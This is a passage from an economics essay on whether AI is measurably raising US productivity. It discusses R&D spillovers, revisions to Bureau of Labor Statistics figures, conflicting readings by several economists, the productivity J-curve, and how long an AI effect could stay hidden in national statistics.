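Korinek and colleagues included faster research in their model and found that it adds little by 2030. In the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is 0.6% larger than without AI. The model gives research a fixed share of GDP, so a country that AI makes 5% richer does 5% more research. That would raise TFP growth from about 1% a year to 1.05% at most. But AI may help research much more than it helps the average business, as METR's evidence on the pace of progress at Anthropic suggests. The model also leaves out some of the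 ways in which research and automation speed each other up, and Korinek and colleagues say their figure is probably a lower bound.

### Knowledge that competitors copy

New knowledge is also the clearest case in which a gain at one firm understates the gain for everyone. When a firm spends money on research, firms that use similar technology learn from its discoveries, but firms that sell similar products lose customers to it. Both effects are part of *c* in the earlier equation, so a study has to separate them to see which is larger.

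Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, did this for US companies by measuring how close firms were in technology and, separately, in the products they sold. Firms with good prospects tend to spend more on research, so the researchers used changes in federal and state tax breaks, which made research cheaper for some firms than for others regardless of their prospects.

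They found that learning clearly outweighed business stealing. The total return to society was at least twice the return to the firm that paid for the research. *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?* (Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen, 2018) extended the data to 2015 and found that the ratio of social to private returns had increased from about 3 to 4. Smaller firms generated less benefit for others, because more of them work in technical niches where few firms can use their discoveries.

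This evidence applies better to some uses of AI than to others. Buying chatbot licences creates no knowledge for competitors to copy, and they can buy the same licences. An insurer that works out how to rebuild its claims department around AI does create such knowledge, and rivals can hire its managers or imitate its methods. A study comparing the insurer with its rivals would find a productivity gap that shrinks as they copy it. Once they caught up, the measured effect would be zero, although every insurer had become more productive.

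## What national statistics show

National statistics add up the output and hours of every business, including the shop that lost customers to a rival with AI and the insurer that copied a competitor's methods. Comparisons between firms tend to miss both effects. But economists cannot observe how fast US productivity would have grown without AI, so they have to estimate it.

### The latest American figures

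Output per hour at American businesses outside farming was 2.4% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). In that quarter alone it grew at an annual rate of 4.9%, the fastest since 2020. (An annual rate is what a quarter's growth would come to if it continued for a year.)

Productivity growth has averaged 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, well above the 1.5% average from 2007 to 2019 but close to the 2.2% average since 1947. The recent pickup is therefore relative to an unusually slow period.

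The gains are also uneven. Over the latest year, output per hour fell 0.1% in manufacturing and rose 5.0% at non-financial corporations. Those corporations produce more than half of the sector's output, so either output per hour fell at other businesses, such as banks and partnerships, or the two series measure output differently.

### Three readings of the pickup

The first version of Imas's review found no clear AI gains in national data, but the March 2026 update reports signs of them. Imas changed position because the Bureau of Labor Statistics had lowered its estimates of hours worked for every quarter from spring 2024 to autumn 2025 and left output unchanged, which raised estimated output per hour.

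Imas cites two economists who read the new figures the same way. Brynjolfsson noted that payrolls had grown by about 403,000 fewer jobs than first reported while GDP kept growing strongly, and estimated productivity growth in 2025 at about 2.7%, nearly double the average of the previous decade. Furman, previously a sceptic, found output per hour 2.2% above the level the Congressional Budget Office had predicted before the pandemic. Furman also relied on the growing number of business-level studies. If economists use those studies to interpret the national figures, the figures can't independently confirm the studies.

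The figures have changed again since March. The table shows annualized growth in output per hour, as reported by Truflation's *Labor Productivity Shows Solid Increase Despite Q4 Revisions*, Quartz (2026) and the Bureau.

| Quarter | First estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.8% | 1.8% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 3.6% | 4.9% |

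Furman's figure for growth over the year to the end of 2025 fell from 2.8% to 2.5% after the first of these revisions. The March data showed a rate of 5.2% for the third quarter of 2025. The Bureau must have lowered that too, because it now describes 4.9% as the highest rate since 2020.

Federal Reserve Board economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI has had a small effect on national productivity so far, and that the pickup in productivity mostly reflects things that happened before generative AI spread. Most firms still use AI lightly or not at all. The economists do, however, expect large and lasting effects later.

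Syverson's paper for the Economic Innovation Group dates the start of faster productivity growth, about 2.2% a year, to mid-2022. That was a few months before ChatGPT came out, when spending on AI was still tiny compared with the economy. The timing better fits the pandemic-era rise in job changes and new businesses. The exact date is uncertain because the pandemic first raised measured productivity and then lowered it. Syverson concludes that AI was probably not the only initial cause but could be contributing now, and that nobody can yet be sure.

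These readings conflict less than they seem to, because Imas focuses mainly on 2025 and the Federal Reserve economists on the whole period since the pandemic. The timing is good evidence that AI did not start the acceleration, but weak evidence about what has kept it going. Imas was also writing soon after a very strong quarter, while Carollo and colleagues did most of their analysis in June 2026, when the latest quarterly figure was 0.3%.

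### Industries that use AI most

Researchers can regain a comparison group by checking whether productivity has sped up more in industries that use more AI. Syverson compared each sector's share of firms using AI with the change in its contribution to national productivity growth between 2007–19 and 2019–25. Sectors with more AI sped up more, but the link is weak enough that it could be due to chance.

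Much of the correlation's weakness comes from retail, where productivity growth sped up a lot even though the industry uses little AI. Without retail, the correlation more than doubles. Syverson warns against relying on this result, since a researcher who drops an industry after seeing the chart can make a chance pattern look real.

Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City ran a similar test on quarterly data. From late 2023 to mid-2025, productivity typically grew about 2 percentage points a year faster in industries where the share of firms using AI was 10 points higher. But information and professional services, which use a lot of AI, were already among the largest contributors to growth before the pandemic. AI use explained less than 3% of the differences between industries in how much their contributions had changed since the 2010s. Manufacturing's contribution rose more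 than the information sector's, even though manufacturing used less AI.

When industries are ranked by their contribution to productivity growth, the weakest, which make up about 64% of the economy, together added nothing between mid-2022 and mid-2025. If chatbots were already speeding up office work everywhere, one would expect more widespread growth, although early adopters may be gaining first.

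Productivity in the information sector has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived, and much faster than in the whole economy, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). But this sector includes companies that sell AI, and Carollo and colleagues report that the makers of AI models now account for a noticeable part of the software industry's output.

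If an AI company with a small staff sells $1 billion of subscriptions to other businesses, output per hour in the information sector rises. But if the subscriptions don't help the customers produce more, the customers' value added falls by the $1 billion they paid, and the economy as a whole gains nothing. A sector can therefore grow at other sectors' expense, much as a firm can grow at its rivals' expense.

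### Building AI and using it

Building a data centre adds to national output, whether or not the AI inside ever makes anyone more productive. A Federal Reserve staff note (2026) therefore separates growth led by AI investment from a transformation of how people work, and finds limited signs of transformation in national output and job data.

Investment can also raise output per hour by moving people into more valuable work. Suppose people in a country work 1,000 hours, each producing $100, and 10 of those hours move to designing AI chips, where an hour produces $300. Average output per hour rises by 2%, even if nobody has used AI yet.

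Once a data centre is running, its servers give workers more equipment, which raises labour productivity further but not total factor productivity (TFP). Businesses also work their staff and machines harder when demand is strong, which can look like higher productivity for a while.

*AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (Frey, 2026) cites a San Francisco Fed measure that removes the effect of using workers and equipment more intensively. It grew by only 0.2% over a year. Frey compares this with the 1.8% rate of labour productivity growth for the last quarter of 2025, but the 2.5% growth over the whole year is a fairer comparison. Frey also calls the adjusted measure labour productivity, but links to the bank's data on total factor productivity (TFP), which excludes gains from extra equipment. If the 0.2% is a TFP figure, such gains explain part of the gap. Either way,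 it leaves little room for a large AI effect in 2025, though the adjustment is itself an estimate.

Official accounts do not list AI separately, so *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) infers its effect from industry data. The paper's main model links AI to higher productivity and a shift towards younger workers, but the results depend on which model is used. The shift is also hard to reconcile with payroll data showing that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 has fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI.

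### Quality and reorganisation

Statisticians measure real output by dividing spending by a price index. Carollo and colleagues note that software prices have risen, perhaps partly because products now include AI features. If a licence goes from $100 to $110 and the new version is 10% more useful, real output has risen by 10%. If statisticians treat the price increase as inflation, they record no growth.

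Productivity statistics can also miss gains in health care. Imas describes a breast cancer screening trial in which AI support reduced scan readings by 44% and raised the number of cancers found by 29%. A count of screenings would miss the most valuable result, the extra cancers found. The main US productivity series also excludes government and non-profit institutions, which run many hospitals, so it would not include even the radiologists' time saved there.

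Companies also spend money on reorganising themselves around AI, and the national accounts mostly don't treat this as investment. In a firm of 100 people who each produce $1,000 of output a week, five might spend a year redesigning how the firm works. Measured output would fall by 5% with no change in hours. If those five had built an office building instead, the national accounts would have counted it as output. The next year they return to their old jobs, and the redesign raises everyone's output by 8%. Measured weekly output per worker then rises from $950 to $1,080, or 14%.

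Economists call this pattern the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity dips before it rises. According to Syverson, the understatement could last more than a decade with earlier technologies. The plants that lost productivity after adopting industrial AI are a small-scale example.

The J-curve is a good reason to be patient, but it can fit almost any result, since its supporters can read flat productivity as the dip and rising productivity as the recovery. To test it, researchers would need to measure how much firms spend on reorganising.

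### How long an effect could stay hidden

The size of AI's effect matters as much as how well statisticians measure it. BMO, a Canadian bank, reports that the US Congressional Budget Office assumes generative AI will add about 0.1 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth, and that researchers at Anthropic expect it to add 1.0 to 1.2 percentage points to labour productivity growth.

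For a rough idea of how soon such effects would stand out, suppose that annual productivity growth typically lands about 1.5 points above or below its average. Averaging over more years makes chance matter less. An effect becomes about twice as large as the remaining noise after this many years:

years = (2 × 1.5 ÷ effect)²

| AI's effect on annual growth | Years until it stands out |
|---|---|
| 0.1 points (the CBO's assumption) | 900 |
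| 0.7 points (close to Aghion and Bunel's forecast) | 18 |
| 1.1 points (middle of Anthropic's range) | 7 |

The formula assumes that economists know exactly how fast productivity would have grown without AI, and that each year's swing is independent of the last. Some swings reverse, as the pandemic's did, which would shorten the wait. Changes in the trend unrelated to AI would lengthen it, and there have been several. For example, growth fell from nearly 3% a year between 1995 and 2004 to about 1.5% in the 2010s.

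Even a large productivity gain in one occupation can be too small to see in national statistics. If support agents do 2% of a country's work and all of them become 15% more productive, national output per hour gets a one-time rise of about 0.3%. That is about the same size as a recent revision to the national figures. The Bureau's first estimate of growth over the year to the third quarter of 2026, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent from third quarter 2025*, was 0.3 points below the current one. Flat national productivity would therefore be no reason to doubt that the agents became faster.

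Imas quotes two estimates that show how uncertain AI's effect on national productivity is. The Penn Wharton Budget Model puts AI's contribution to TFP growth in 2025 at 0.01 percentage points, while the St. Louis Fed estimates that AI may have raised labour productivity by as much as 1.3% since ChatGPT's release. The higher figure relies on workers' reports of how much time they saved, and METR's first trial found such reports unreliable. But 1.3% over about three years is only about 0.4 percentage points a year, which could easily be part of the recent pickup in productivity growth.

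Rising national productivity doesn't confirm the trials' results either. Chinese sellers with AI could have taken every extra order from other shops, and a country's productivity could still rise because its companies were building data centres or its retailers had become more efficient. Syverson is right that AI becomes a more plausible cause the longer the acceleration lasts. But even after ten more years of 2.3% growth, economists could not tell from the growth rate whether it came from faster support agents, new products or the servers.
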